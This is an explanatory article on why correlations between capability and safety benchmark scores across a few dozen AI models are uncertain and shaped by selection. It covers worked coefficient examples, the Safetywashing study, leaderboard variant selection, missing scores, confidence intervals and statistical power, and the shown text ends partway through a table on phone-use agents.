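# Small samples and selection effects in correlations computed across AI models

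## What it means to correlate two metrics across AI models

A correlation across AI models is a number between -1 and +1 that measures how consistently models that score high on one test also score high on another. Researchers compute correlations to find out whether more capable models are safer, whether two honesty tests give high scores to the same models, or whether a new safety test adds anything to existing tests. The models used to compute the correlation are called the panel, which usually contains a few dozen models. Researchers nearly always extend their conclusions beyond the panel to a target population, such as all current chat models or those that developers will release next year.

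Researchers who correlate two metrics across AI models use models that companies have released, that they can download or reach through an API (an online interface for programs), and that give usable answers on the test. The resulting sample is small and, unlike a pollster's, not drawn at random from a population.

### One row per model

The raw material is a table with one row per model and one column per metric. Some columns hold alignment metrics, meaning scores meant to capture safe, honest or harmless behaviour. Others hold results on tests of general ability, which researchers often boil down to one capability score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, printed such a table for 18 models released in 2024 and 2025. Five of its rows look like this:

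| Model | GPQA (%) | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent robustness | AgentHarm safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 53.6 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.3 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Higher is better in every column. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. R-Judge shows a model the logs of AI agents at work, and specificity is the share of harmless logs that the model correctly calls harmless. InjecAgent plants hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, and robustness is the share of attacks that fail. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful jobs; its safety score is one minus the average share of the grading criteria that the agent met. (A model too weak to finish a harmful job therefore counts as safe, which may be part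 of why the smallest model here has the best score.)

R-Judge has 571 logs, and Wang and colleagues ran 300 InjecAgent items and 44 AgentHarm behaviours, but each benchmark gives only one score per model. In a correlation across models, each data point is a model or, strictly, the version of it that was running on the day of the test. Another thousand questions would make each score more precise but would leave the number of data points at 18.

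This is easy to forget when the item counts are large. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate phones, scored them on 684 safety-critical moments and 7,168 steps of general phone use. General capability correlated at 0.906 with one safety score and at 0.239 with another. Both correlations come from eight models, and the study reports them only as descriptions of those eight, which seems right.

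Answers to individual questions can help show whether two benchmarks measure the same ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and tested, for pairs of benchmarks, whether one underlying ability per model predicts its right and wrong answers on both as well as two separate abilities do. Using individual answers doesn't increase the number of models in the sample. When Desai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their correlations between benchmarks, they resampled whole families of models and kept the questions fixed.

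### Pearson, Spearman and Kendall

Three coefficients are in common use. The Pearson correlation, r, measures how near the points lie to a straight line. For each model, take its distance from the column mean on both metrics and multiply the two distances. Then add up the products and divide by the value that the sum would reach if the points lay exactly on a rising line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

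In the five rows above, the mean GPQA score is 54.7 and the mean AgentHarm safety score is 0.598. Llama-3.1-8B is 24.3 points below the GPQA mean and 0.292 above the AgentHarm mean, and the product of these deviations is −7.10. The products for the other four models are +3.83, +0.14, +0.30 and +3.87. The five products add up to about 1.04, and dividing by the denominator, 19.06, gives an r of 0.05.

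The Spearman correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two models tie, there is a shortcut, with d for the difference between a model's two ranks and n for the number of models:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

| Model | GPQA rank | AgentHarm rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| Mistral-Large | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
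| o3-mini | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The squares add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/120 = 0.

Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two metrics rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Five models make ten pairs. In six of them, the model with the higher GPQA score also has the higher AgentHarm score. In the other four, all of which involve Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the higher GPQA score has the lower AgentHarm score, so τ = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This definition makes τ the easiest of the three coefficients to put into words. *Correlation analysis in clinical and experimental studies* (Miot, 2018) gives the example of τ = 0.60, where 80% of pairs agree and 20% disagree.

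Without Llama-3.1-8B, the remaining four models have the same order on both metrics, so ρ and τ jump to +1 and r to 0.99. Over all 18 rows of the table, ρ is about +0.11. The five rows used here keep the arithmetic easy and show how much one row can change a correlation, but they support no conclusion about capability and safety.

Most studies of AI benchmarks use Spearman. Pearson assumes a roughly linear relation and normally distributed values, as Miot notes, whereas rank coefficients such as Spearman need only one metric to rise or fall consistently as the other rises. That suits benchmark scores, which bunch up near the ceiling and have no natural scale. But ranks discard the size of the gaps between scores. In the full table, four models with AgentHarm scores between 0.60 and 0.62 take four neighbouring ranks, and a rerun could easily reorder them.

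### What a high or a low correlation is evidence for

Psychologists worked out the logic of these comparisons for tests of people. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked for two kinds of evidence before trusting a new test. The test should agree with other measures of the same property, preferably ones that use a different method (convergent validity), and it should differ from measures of other properties (discriminant validity).

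A test lacks discriminant validity if it correlates too strongly with tests of other traits. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a test of "social intelligence" that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its subtests correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, but with subtests of mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. These data gave no reason to treat what the social subtests measured as a separate trait.

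Someone who proposes a new property claims that it is distinct from the familiar ones. A correlation near zero with a familiar property supports this claim, because the correlation could have turned out high. But a test that produced random numbers would correlate with nothing, so a low correlation is weak evidence of distinctness, or discriminant validity, unless the test also correlates with something it should. A real relation can also go undetected in a small panel of models. Wang and colleagues found no detectable link between three safety scores and success at ordinary tasks after adjusting for general knowledge. They declined to call this discriminant validity because, with about twenty models, they could have missed a sizeable link.

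A shared method may also be an alternative explanation for a high correlation. Two questionnaires, for example, may agree because both are questionnaires. Desai and colleagues found this effect in AI benchmarks. When they sorted tests by answer format (multiple choice, free response with exact matching, free response with a language model as judge), a shared format predicted agreement between two tests about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

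Hardly any AI benchmark has itself passed such checks, so researchers have no trusted measure to compare others against, a problem that Campbell and Fiske's readers had to a lesser degree. Desai and colleagues therefore compared whole groups of benchmarks. Safety tests with the same label often correlated only weakly, and some correlations were negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. The researchers don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, since a word like "bias" may cover several properties. Among capability tests, reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as well across labels as within them. One popular bias measure, accuracy on the BBQ question set, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests.

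### The Safetywashing study

The standard example of this kind of analysis is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), though the models it covers are long out of date. Ren, Basart and colleagues suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, so that a developer could train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, they tested safety benchmarks for discriminant validity against capability.

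They began with 27 base models, trained only to continue text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. They ran every model on twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HellaSwag (common sense). The scores for each group form a table like the one above, with twelve columns. They rescaled each column to mean 0 and variance 1 so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.

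Next they extracted the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the twelve columns on which the models differ most. A model's value on this component is its capability score. The component explains 70.8% of the total variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models. The chat scores ran from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B down to −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. These scores are relative to the panel, because adding or removing models shifts the means, the variances and the weights.

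Finally, they adjusted the safety metrics so that a higher score always meant a safer model, then computed each metric's Spearman correlation with the capability score. They report correlations as percentages, so 78.7% means ρ = 0.787.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | quality of conversation, graded by a language model | 78.7% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | users' votes between two anonymous answers | 62.1% | – |
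| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% | 70.3% |
| TruthfulQA (MC1) | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 69.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | stereotypes | 28.5% | −31.6% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | social bias | −37.3% | 30.8% |
| HarmBench with GCG | resisting automated jailbreaks | −28.4% | −61.5% |
| Sycophancy | not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −65.6% |

Ren and colleagues gave two reference points for what counts as a high correlation. The mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%, and their own capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average for chat models. They treated anything below 40% as low. By these criteria, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which they took as the standard tests of alignment with human preferences, looked much like capability tests. About half of the safety benchmarks they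 examined were highly correlated with capability.

The 40% threshold is a convention, and Ren and colleagues don't derive it from anything. It also works poorly for negative values. Sycophancy, at −66.8%, is "below 40%" but strongly related to capability, with more capable models tending to do worse. (Desai and colleagues used the size of the correlation and ignored its sign when they tested whether a benchmark was mislabeled.) A high correlation doesn't show why two sets of scores agree. The safety test may be a capability test under another name, which is how Ren and colleagues read it, but greater capability may also make models behave better, or the developers with the most computing power may put more work into safety training. Ren and colleagues caution that a low correlation is weak evidence about whether a benchmark is good.

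The 26 chat models listed in their appendix all have openly downloadable weights and come from eight developers. Eight of the models are sizes of a single series, Alibaba's Qwen1.5, and five more are Meta's Llama models. Ren and colleagues left out closed models mainly because they could not easily obtain the probabilities that some tests require. When they added GPT-4o in a side analysis, it scored clearly above every open model, so the strongest systems of the day lay outside the panel's range. They computed the Chatbot Arena figure from fewer than 26 models because they dropped those that the Arena did not list. The gap between 78.7% and 62.1% may therefore come partly from the difference in models, as well as from the difference in tests.

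The choice between base and chat models also mattered. Ren and colleagues say that their analysis generally does not change markedly with base models, which is fair for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and sycophancy. But the correlations for both bias tests in the table change sign, and the jailbreak correlation more than doubles in size. Some of this must reflect what chat training does to a model, though with 26 or 27 rows it is hard to say how much.

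Even when calculated without error, a figure such as 78.7% may not hold for models outside the panel. Chance alone can move a correlation from 26 models far from its value in the target population, so it needs a confidence interval. A panel that runs from half a billion to 180 billion parameters includes very weak and very strong models, and the same two tests may agree far less among models of similar strength, an effect called range restriction. Selection can also create, hide or reverse a relation when both properties influence which models get into the panel, an effect called Berkson's bias.

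## How a model comes to be in the sample

A model must pass six steps to be included in a correlation table. A developer trains it and chooses it for release, researchers get access to it, a leaderboard or study includes it, the model finishes the test, and someone publishes the score. Capability, price, openness and sometimes safety itself affect which models pass all six.

### Training and release

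Developers train what they can pay for and expect to use, usually in series of related models such as the eight Qwen1.5 sizes in Ren and colleagues' panel. Many combinations of properties are rare. In the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, which presents a capability score built from many benchmarks, one of the index's makers guessed that developers of closed models focus much less on models trained with under about 10^25 operations. If so, the small models in a panel are mostly open, and a correlation with size partly reflects openness.

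At the end of development, a company usually has several versions of a model and releases one. Capability, price, refusals and popularity with test users may all affect the choice, and outsiders rarely learn anything about the versions it didn't release.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, got a partial view of them through Chatbot Arena, where a statistical model turns users' votes into one score per model. From battles they collected between January and March 2025, they counted 27 anonymous variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. Google had ten, the startup Reka had one, and universities had none. A company could look at all its private scores and publish only the best model. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

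Meta's leaderboard entry differed from the model that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made clearer that the entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please human voters. Anyone who combined that score with safety results for the downloadable weights would have treated two different models as one.

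Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to measure how much private testing can raise a score. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. They also simulated a company that tests many variants and keeps the best, but the gains they report are inconsistent. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from twenty.

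Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depends on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. It estimated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes add about 11 points, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It also said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use such tests. A rough calculation supports Arena's smaller figure. With 3,000 votes against equal opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-scoring of 50 equally good variants would on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

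Arena also pointed out, correctly, that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. This hardly answers the criticism, because a company that keeps the highest-scoring of many equally good variants benefits from this kind of chance difference. Willison objected that the operators' first replies did not address the choice among dozens of variants.

New votes correct the released model's score, but the other variants are still missing from the sample. Arena considers choosing among variants useful because it helps companies find their best model. But it also means that the sample contains models picked partly for winning votes. These models may win more votes than their accuracy or caution would predict, so the correlation between votes and other metrics may differ from the correlation among all the versions that companies trained.

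### Why the best score is usually too high

The top score on a benchmark usually includes some luck. If a model solves 79.2% of a benchmark's 500 tasks, and the tasks are a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of its score is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. Among ten models of exactly this ability whose scores vary independently, each score is right on average, but the highest is on average 1.54 standard errors, or 2.8 points, too high. With two models, the excess is 1.0 point.

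Real models all face the same tasks, so an easy set raises all their scores together, and only luck that differs between models can affect which one wins. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the excess on actual leaderboards with a form of bootstrap, which draws new samples from existing data. They drew a smaller set of tasks at random, ranked all models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on that set exceeded the same model's score on the full benchmark. They averaged this excess over 5,000 draws and scaled it down, because a smaller set gives noisier scores than the full one.

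The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and 173 entries, tied at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues put the excess at 0.90 points. The record rose 13 times during 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.90 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the excess ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 tasks) to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 tasks). To check their correction, they ranked models on half of the tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73.

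Inflated scores change a correlation only when the inflation differs between models, because adding the same constant to every score leaves both the Pearson and the Spearman coefficient unchanged. A company that tried 27 variants gets a larger boost from luck on a benchmark than one that tried a single model, and that luck doesn't carry over to a safety test. The correction that Xu and colleagues propose can't fix this, because it assumes a fixed pool of models whose scores are all visible.

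Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, started from what outsiders can see, the margin between two listed models, and asked how many hidden variants could lie behind it before it stops being evidence that the provider has a better model. They divided the margin by its standard error to get a value z. For a single attempt, z must exceed 1.645 if equal models are to pass only 5% of the time. With 27 independent attempts, the chance p that any one of them passes must satisfy

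1 − (1 − p)^27 = 0.05

This gives p = 0.0019 and a threshold of about 2.9. Variants of one model make many of the same mistakes, so 27 variants offer fewer chances for a lucky score than 27 independent attempts would. Yang and Chen found them equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts, depending on how strongly their scores correlate, which puts the threshold between about 2.3 and 2.8. The true number of variants and their correlation are private, so the method can only assess each claim under assumed values for both. The count of 27 comes from Chatbot Arena, and Yang and Chen use it only as a reference point.

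They then examined 394 adjacent-rank claims on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average score on six benchmarks. The median z was 0.17. In 391 of the 394 cases, z was below 1.645, so the margin gave no good evidence of a difference even without any hidden variants. The claim to first place, with z = 2.61, passes as a single attempt. With 27 attempts, it passes only if the variants' scores correlate at 0.69 or more, which nobody outside the company can check. The required correlation rises to 0.85 once the calculation allows for uncertainty in its estimated inputs.

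The 391 failures don't mean that the whole ranking is noise, because neighbours in a list of nearly 400 models are bound to be close, and the top and bottom of the list surely differ. But in a panel of near-equal models, margins this small make the ranks used in a Spearman correlation unreliable.

### Access, withdrawal and entry rules

Researchers can use a closed model only while its developer offers it through an API, but they can run an open model indefinitely if they have the hardware. Some tests also need probabilities that an API may not return, as Ren and colleagues found.

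Leaderboards retire models too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models on Chatbot Arena had almost stopped appearing in battles, although there were only 47 models on the operators' list of retired models. The 205 made up 80% of the proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the open ones. The leaderboard's policy allowed it to retire a model when there were newer models in the same series or when other companies offered better models at the same price or less, so weaker and older models were retired first.

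A retired model's score also depends on the questions users asked while it was active. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A researcher who uses the full list therefore compares scores based on different sets of questions, but dropping the retired models removes most of the weaker ones.

The entry rules change over time. Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, admit only "first-party foundation models" that are available to the global public as weights, through an API or in a service such as a chatbot app. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and it is removed if its developer withdraws access within 30 days. The version of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, had no first-party condition and required general availability without specifying that it be global. A model available in only one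 country, or a developer's adaptation of another developer's model, may therefore have qualified in April but not now. Developers may still test several variants in private, but the leaderboard marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release.

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the Epoch Capabilities Index covers 264 models and draws on 59 benchmarks, and it leaves out models from before 2023 and those with fewer than four benchmark scores. Epoch AI gives priority to the strongest models when it runs tests and acknowledged that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier", so a small model is more likely to miss the four-score minimum. The minimum doesn't apply everywhere. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives a cybersecurity score to some models that have no general score, and a correlation between the two indices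 would have to leave those models out.

When a model has results at several settings, such as different amounts of thinking time, the index uses its highest score on each benchmark. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do at its best, but the highest of several noisy scores is also likely to be a lucky one, so models run at many settings gain a little over models run once.

Safety leaderboards tend to select models by prominence. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs an AI Dashboard whose Risk Index averages six tests of high-risk behaviour. According to its *AISN #66*, the center tests every model itself, which makes the scores comparable, but it covers only frontier systems. A correlation across those systems can't show how safety changes between weak and strong models.

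Some safety comparisons are meant to compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades AI developers. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists one model for each of eight companies, with average safety scores from 0.40 for xAI's Grok-4 to 0.93 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Using one model per company avoids counting near-copies several times, but with eight models a researcher can't separate the effect of a model's capability from that of its maker's policies.

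### Missing scores

Even a model listed on a leaderboard may lack scores on some benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) counted the missing scores on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs all the tests itself. On July 6, 2026, the leaderboard had 548 configurations, each a model at one reasoning-effort setting. Zhu wanted to know whether benchmarks of paid professional work measure anything that academic tests don't.

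Zhu set two inclusion thresholds. A benchmark stayed if at least sixty models had a score on it, and a model stayed if it had scores on at least eight of the thirteen benchmarks that passed. One benchmark of office work, APEX-Agents, failed with 26 models. Zhu also set aside MMMU-Pro, which requires models to read images and had scores for only 204 configurations. That left twelve benchmarks and the following models:

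| Condition | Configurations left |
|---|---|
| On the leaderboard | 548 |
| Scores on at least 8 of 13 benchmarks | 421 |
| Also scores on the three sparsest economic benchmarks | 103 |
| Scores on all 12 benchmarks | 96 |

Most of the loss comes from those three economic benchmarks: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work on a computer's command line) and τ³-Banking (customer service for a bank). They had scores for only 112 to 121 of the 421 configurations, while GPQA had scores for all 421. Zhu set the thresholds based on the number of scores, without looking at the scores themselves. This rules out moving a threshold to get a more pleasing result, but the 96 remaining configurations may still not be typical of the 548.

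How much the gaps matter depends on why they are there. Statisticians call scores *missing at random* if, among models with the same known data, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on what the missing score would have been. If it does depend on that, the scores are *missing not at random*. Write X for what is known about a model, Y for the score in question, and R = 1 if somebody has measured it. Scores are missing at random if

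P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X)

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because the gaps may depend strongly on X. Suppose that Artificial Analysis chose models for τ³-Banking only by their release date and their scores on older tests. Two models have the same date and the same older scores, but one would complete 40% of the banking tasks and the other 10%. Both are equally likely to be tested, so the scores are missing at random, even though old and weak models are rarely tested. Now suppose that the company also skips models that handled tools badly in an informal trial. The 10% model is then more likely than the 40% model to lack a score, so the scores are missing not at random.

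In the first case, researchers can learn from the tested models how banking scores depend on dates and older scores, then estimate a correlation for all 421. One common method is multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and averages the results. It works only if the relation among tested models also holds for the untested ones, which is doubtful when the untested ones are much weaker. A plain correlation over the complete rows describes only those rows. In the second case, no method can recover the correlation without an assumption about the untested models. Researchers can't tell from the table alone which case applies, because they would need the missing values to find out.

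The gaps here are clearly related to date and capability, since the economic benchmarks are new and mostly have scores for frontier models. Only the operator could say whether the gaps also depend on expected results. Zhu used the 96 complete rows, did not fill in missing scores, and limited the conclusions to those 96. The original plan included two checks using methods for missing data, but Zhu did not run them.

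MMMU-Pro is a different problem because a model that can't accept images has no score to estimate, so imputation would invent one. Requiring the benchmark would have cut the 96 complete rows to at most 66, all for models that accept images. Tests of AI agents can filter the sample similarly when they drop models that can't call tools or that produce malformed output.

The last filter is publication. Developers often choose which results to include in their own reports, and they are more likely to include good ones. When a company leaves out a safety score because it is poor, the score is missing not at random, meaning that its absence depends on its value. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report selectively, and it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. For a long time, safety results had less of this independent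 coverage. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) noted that no mechanism ensured that major models were run on safety benchmarks, while capability tests had several standard leaderboards.

Tables built from such reports have more empty cells than scores. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) used a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, compiled from papers and model cards (the documents that developers publish with a model). Only 33.8% of its cells had a score. If the gaps were independent, two benchmarks would share 0.338² × 83, or about nine models. Popular benchmarks share more and obscure ones fewer, and each correlation comes from a different set of models. Smola judged the overlap too small to estimate the correlations well. A second table, which pooled nine leaderboards, had 118 models and 114 benchmarks, with scores in 31.2% of its cells.

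### Are the released models the whole population?

One could accept all these filters and still argue that sampling is not a problem, because the number of released models is finite and a study that tests all of them has nothing left to estimate. On this view, the study should have no sampling error, just as a national census has none.

The standard formula for sampling from a finite population agrees, up to a point. If researchers draw n models at random from a population of N, the usual standard error shrinks by the factor

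√[(N − n) / (N − 1)]

The factor is zero when n = N, but few panels include nearly all released models. Zhu has complete rows for 96 of 421 models, which gives a factor of 0.88. Even if those 96 had been drawn at random, the uncertainty about the other 325 would be only 12% smaller than the usual formula gives.

Even in a true census of models, the scores are noisy, because they would differ slightly with other tasks or another run. Yang and Chen and Xu and colleagues therefore treat the models as fixed and the tasks as a sample. This suits their question of whether one listed model really beats another.

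The main reply is that most interesting conclusions apply beyond the listed models. "This safety test mostly measures capability" is a claim about what would happen if someone gave the test to any suitable model, including one that doesn't exist yet. The list is also partly accidental. If Meta had released another of its Llama 4 variants, the row for Llama 4 would hold different numbers, even with the same benchmarks. A correlation across the list can therefore depend on which variant a company happened to pick, as well as on the tests themselves.

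| Claim | Models it concerns | Is the panel only a sample? |
|---|---|---|
| These two tests ranked the listed models in nearly the same order | Those on the list | No, but the scores contain noise |
| Among models now on sale, the more capable ones are safer | All models on sale | Yes, unless the study tested all of them |
| This safety test mostly measures capability | Any model that could take the test | Yes |
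| Next year's more capable models will be safer | Models that nobody has released yet | Yes, and it comes from an earlier period |

The whole-population view suits the first claim. It also suits the second if the study tested every model on sale. That is enough for a buyer choosing among eight available systems. The purely descriptive correlations in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* also stay within these limits.

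Writers can easily slip from claims about the models in a sample to claims about a larger group. Zhu calls the leaderboard a convenience sample and says that the results apply only to it. But Zhu also computes confidence intervals by resampling the models, as if they represented a larger group, and ends with advice to anyone who builds a new benchmark. The intervals are still useful because they show how far a result depends on a few models, but the advice is justified only if the results hold for the larger group.

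Forecasts about future models need the most caution. In Zhu's 96 configurations, release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the main capability factor (R² = 0.505). Next year's models will lie further along that trend, beyond the panel's data. An ordinary confidence interval for a correlation doesn't account for this extrapolation, because it assumes that the models are a random sample from the target population.

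## What a correlation from a few dozen models can show

Two random samples of 26 models from the same population would give different correlations between the same metrics. Released models aren't a random sample, but the mathematics of random sampling shows how uncertain a correlation is even before selection distorts it. With only a few dozen models, chance alone can make it hard to tell a "high" correlation from a "low" one.

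### Confidence intervals

Statisticians build a 95% confidence interval with a method that captures the true value in 95 of every 100 random samples. Adding and subtracting a fixed margin works badly for correlations. Because r can't exceed 1, an estimate of a strong correlation can miss by much more on the low side than on the high side. The statistician Ronald Fisher solved this by stretching the scale:

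z = artanh r = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the Fisher-transformed sample correlation, z = artanh(r), has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models, whatever the true correlation. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z, and applying tanh to both ends converts them back to correlations.

Ren and colleagues' correlation of 0.621 between Chatbot Arena scores and capability becomes 0.727 on Fisher's scale. If it were based on 26 models, the standard error would be 1/√23 = 0.209, giving a 95% interval of 0.318 to 1.135, or 0.31 to 0.81 when converted back to correlations. They had fewer than 26 models for this figure, so the real interval is somewhat wider. For a Spearman correlation, a common adjustment multiplies the standard error by √1.06, which changes the interval to 0.30 to 0.82. The calculations below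 omit this adjustment because its effect is so small.

| Benchmark | Correlation with capability | 95% interval for 26 unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.92 |
| MT-Bench | 0.79 | 0.57 to 0.90 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.62 | 0.31 to 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 | −0.12 to 0.61 |
| HarmBench with GCG | −0.28 | −0.60 to 0.12 |
| Sycophancy | −0.67 | −0.84 to −0.38 |

The intervals for ETHICS and MT-Bench lie entirely above 0.40, the threshold below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, so chance is a poor explanation for their high values. Chatbot Arena's correlation is above the threshold and CrowS-Pairs' is below it, but both intervals include 0.40. A benchmark with a correlation of exactly 0.40 would have an interval from about 0.01 to 0.68, which includes Chatbot Arena's 0.62. With another sample of 26 models, benchmarks in the middle of the scale could easily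 change category.

### The smallest relation a panel can detect

A correlation is significant at the 5% level if at most 5% of samples would give a correlation at least as far from zero when the true correlation is zero. Statistical power is the chance that a study gets a significant result when a relation of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

On Fisher's scale, an estimate is significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true value, and 80% of them fall no more than 0.84 standard errors short of it. For 80% power, the true value must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero, which gives

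minimum detectable correlation = tanh[2.80 / √(n − 3)]

| Models in the panel | Smallest correlation that is significant | Minimum detectable correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 18 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| 26 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

A study needs about 85 unrelated models to detect a true correlation of 0.3 reliably, and about 194 for one of 0.2. Correlations of that size could matter a lot in practice, but most studies of safety metrics are too small to detect them reliably.

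Wang and colleagues did this calculation when they found no detectable link between their safety scores and success at ordinary tasks. The strongest relation was 0.23 in size, but their minimum detectable correlation was about 0.62. They adjusted for general knowledge, which reduces precision about as much as losing one model, so their 19 models give the same figure as 18 in the table. Their result rules out very little, since the interval for AgentHarm, for example, runs from −0.79 to +0.23.

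A few dozen models are enough to show a very strong relation. In *STAMP*, Mahbub and Biswas (2026) tested whether a score computed from familiar images predicts how well image classifiers cope with unfamiliar ones. Across 27 classifiers, the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.905 to 0.984 on five test sets. The lowest bound of the five Fisher intervals was 0.80, and the lowest from a bootstrap over the models was 0.74, which would still be a strong correlation.

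### Significant results that are too large

In a panel of 20 models, only correlations above 0.44 in size are significant. If the true value is 0.3, every significant positive result is therefore an overestimate. Such a study has about a 25% chance of reaching significance, and the significant estimates average about 0.55, nearly twice the true value. With 100 models, the chance of reaching significance rises to 86% and the average significant estimate falls to 0.32.

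The exaggeration comes from filtering the results. If researchers published all their correlations, the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out. If they publish or emphasise only the significant ones, readers mostly see samples in which chance made the correlation look stronger. A striking correlation from a small panel will therefore usually shrink when more models are added, even if the original analysis contained no mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that an apparent trade-off between two safety scores disappeared as their panel grew from 7 models to 18.

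Testing many pairs of metrics makes the problem worse. Ten metrics form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If none of the pairs is truly related, testing each at the 5% level still produces about two significant correlations on average (45 × 0.05). The chance of at least one would be 90% if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction, a simple remedy, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 45 tests and 20 models, a correlation must then exceed about 0.67 to be significant, which makes real relations even harder to detect.

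The source of a hypothesis also matters. Desai and colleagues had 48 benchmarks left after quality checks, which made 1,128 pairs, and they ran formal tests on a few benchmarks that they suspected of measuring something other than their label. They suspected BBQ because earlier researchers had found that its accuracy score behaved like a reasoning test. Their own data supported this (p < 0.001), which is a fair confirmation. But they suspected a second bias benchmark, DecodingTrust-Fair, because it stood out in their own table of correlations, and they tested that suspicion on the same models (p = 0.002). The second p-value is too favourable because it isn't adjusted for the search through the table.

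### How researchers misread a null result

A nonsignificant correlation may mean that there is no relation, or that the panel was too small to detect one. The confidence interval helps distinguish the two. If the whole interval lies near zero, a strong relation is unlikely. If it runs from strongly negative to strongly positive, the study provides almost no information about the relation.

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, the study of eight phone-use agents, shows how easily the second case can be mistaken for the first. At each risky moment, an agent could take a safe action, take an unsafe one or do nothing useful. The table gives each agent's success at ordinary phone tasks, the share of risky moments at which it took any relevant action, and the share of those actions that were safe.

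| Agent | Ordinary tasks (%) | Relevant action (%) | Safe, if relevant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7 | 73.4 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0 | 65.8 | 88.0 |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 31.4 |
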